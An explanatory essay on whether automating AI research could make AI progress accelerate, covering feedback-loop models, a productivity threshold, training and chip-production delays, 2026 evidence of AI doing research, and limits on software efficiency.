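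Davidson, Halperin and colleagues studied such connections between fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They also included an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. They found that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough.

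Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops seem more likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also slower because they depend on new equipment and factories.

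Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy and includes some of these delays. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. AI then automates more tasks, and the economy grows and invests more. Expanding computing capacity quickly costs extra in the model, so a sudden increase in AI researchers doesn't immediately produce many more chips. *GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios and doesn't give a single forecast. Users choose the returns to research, the limits of hardware and how much computation full automation requires. The model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, so it doesn't capture improvements that help large models more than small ones.

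### The 15% threshold

The forecasts above mostly start after AI has taken over at least software research. Cunningham and colleagues instead examined whether current AI systems, working with people, already improve research enough to sustain acceleration. They measured the systems' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale based on many tests.

They estimated that multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raises a model's score by 6.5 points. They assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimated that r was 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input had both been tripling each year. With r = 1, progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research input. Since a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, each point has to increase research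 input by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated how much each point had recently added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

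The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, since people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point. The original calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the score of another. Even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity would increase research input less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

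The threshold could be much lower under other assumptions. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess for all training, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% would then be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the loop is getting stronger and could sustain it in the near future.

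### Training runs and chip production

The formula for step length assumes that every improvement is useful immediately, so in the accelerating case the steps eventually shrink to days and then seconds. But some improvements help only after developers train a new model. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go around the loop once. Ord proves that if the generation time has a fixed minimum above zero, A can't become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the one before.

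Even a short generation time slows progress considerably. In the case above with an r of 1.2 and an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes a month and the formula gives a 12-million-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. If developers instead replace the AI researchers with a better model only every three months, and research input stays constant in between, efficiency grows 4.0-fold in the first three months and 4.6-fold, 5.5-fold and 6.7-fold in the next three periods. Progress still accelerates, but the total gain for the year is only about 690-fold.

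Developers could shorten the wait by improving a finished model with further training or better tools instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to make training itself faster. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation that used one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of training runs each time the pace of progress doubled, and their results hardly changed. This version assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, but Ord expects them to reach a minimum length eventually.

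Hardware takes longer. An advanced chip takes nearly seven months to get from a finished design to a data centre if the factory already exists, and more than two years if a new one has to be built. The six-year period in Davidson and colleagues' simulation would leave time for about ten rounds of chip design in existing factories, but fewer than three if each round needed a new factory. Better chips could speed up AI research within that time, but the infinite growth in the equations is not a realistic forecast.

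### AI systems doing research in 2026

Recent evidence shows AI systems taking over much of the work, but it doesn't yet show how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in lines of code added per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but longer or less useful code would also raise this number.

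A more informative measure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people would otherwise have done all this work, they could now do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). With λ = 0.6, this would make progress about 20% faster, or 9% if experimental compute has half the weight. The calculation leaves out AI's help with the remaining 74%, so the total effect is probably larger, but still far below the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation.

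AI systems are much better at some research tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests from the same period, models generally did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often failed at complex debugging. In September, GPT-6 Astra still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

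This matches the results of the NanoGPT contests, where agents found many small improvements by experimenting but relied mostly on published ideas. An agent that does well on a problem with a clear score may not do as well at deciding which problem to study.

Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects lasting several months. They extrapolate from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can do, assuming this length keeps doubling about every three months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites doubling times of four to seven months from METR's data, which would delay the date by roughly seven months to more than two years.

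In a METR survey of August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI might be able to do all the work of building a successor without making progress three times as fast.

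### Whether human research is a good guide

All these calculations extrapolate from fields where people did the research. If AIs did it instead, the most obvious difference would be that there were more researchers, which helps less than having faster ones.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) considers what happens if better tools for dividing and combining work raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If these tools improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual formula still holds. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, or speeds up and then holds steady.

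AI agents doing research may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, results and everything they have learned. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Trammell proposes measuring how much adding agents helps by giving larger and larger groups a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and comparing their progress over a fixed time.

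The ability of researchers could matter more than their number, as Ho and Whitfill's example of endless copies of GPT-2 suggests. If so, making AI researchers more able would speed up research more than the formula assumes, and the time each step takes could fall faster. Models in which A measures only how efficiently AI runs describe a growing workforce of constant ability, so Ord considers them a lower bound on what might happen.

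Uneven AI abilities could also stop progress after a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half the computation, eliminating all the computation in one would only double overall efficiency. AI might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, because algorithms are easy to test automatically.

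A fixed stock of hardware could have a similar effect, because many past innovations saved more computation in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available training compute.

Nobody knows how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden compared AI with the human brain, which they estimate uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime. If the first AI system able to do all AI research needs 10^28 FLOP of training, its training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They think software could then improve by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, because people learn from far less data than AI could use and spend little of their time studying any one subject. Allowing for uncertainty about the brain as well, they estimate that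 efficiency could improve by a total factor of between 10^6 and 10^16.

Davidson and Houlden describe these figures as partly guesswork. The largest gain they found for a fixed level of performance was about 100-fold over three years, for GPT-2. They assume that r falls steadily as software approaches the limits, so the limits affect progress long before software reaches them. With their median values, r drops from 1.2 to 1 by the time training is about 70 times as efficient, and progress slows from then on.

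A new approach to AI could make all these estimates irrelevant. Davidson and Houlden think that making 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a new approach, and that current methods might stop producing improvements soon after AI takes over the research. AI systems might, for instance, spend the equivalent of centuries developing theories or skills that no human team has had time to develop, and we can infer little from past human research about what they would gain. The first AI systems to do research will probably work much more like people, using existing methods and often under human supervision, so estimates from human research should be most reliable for the first few steps.
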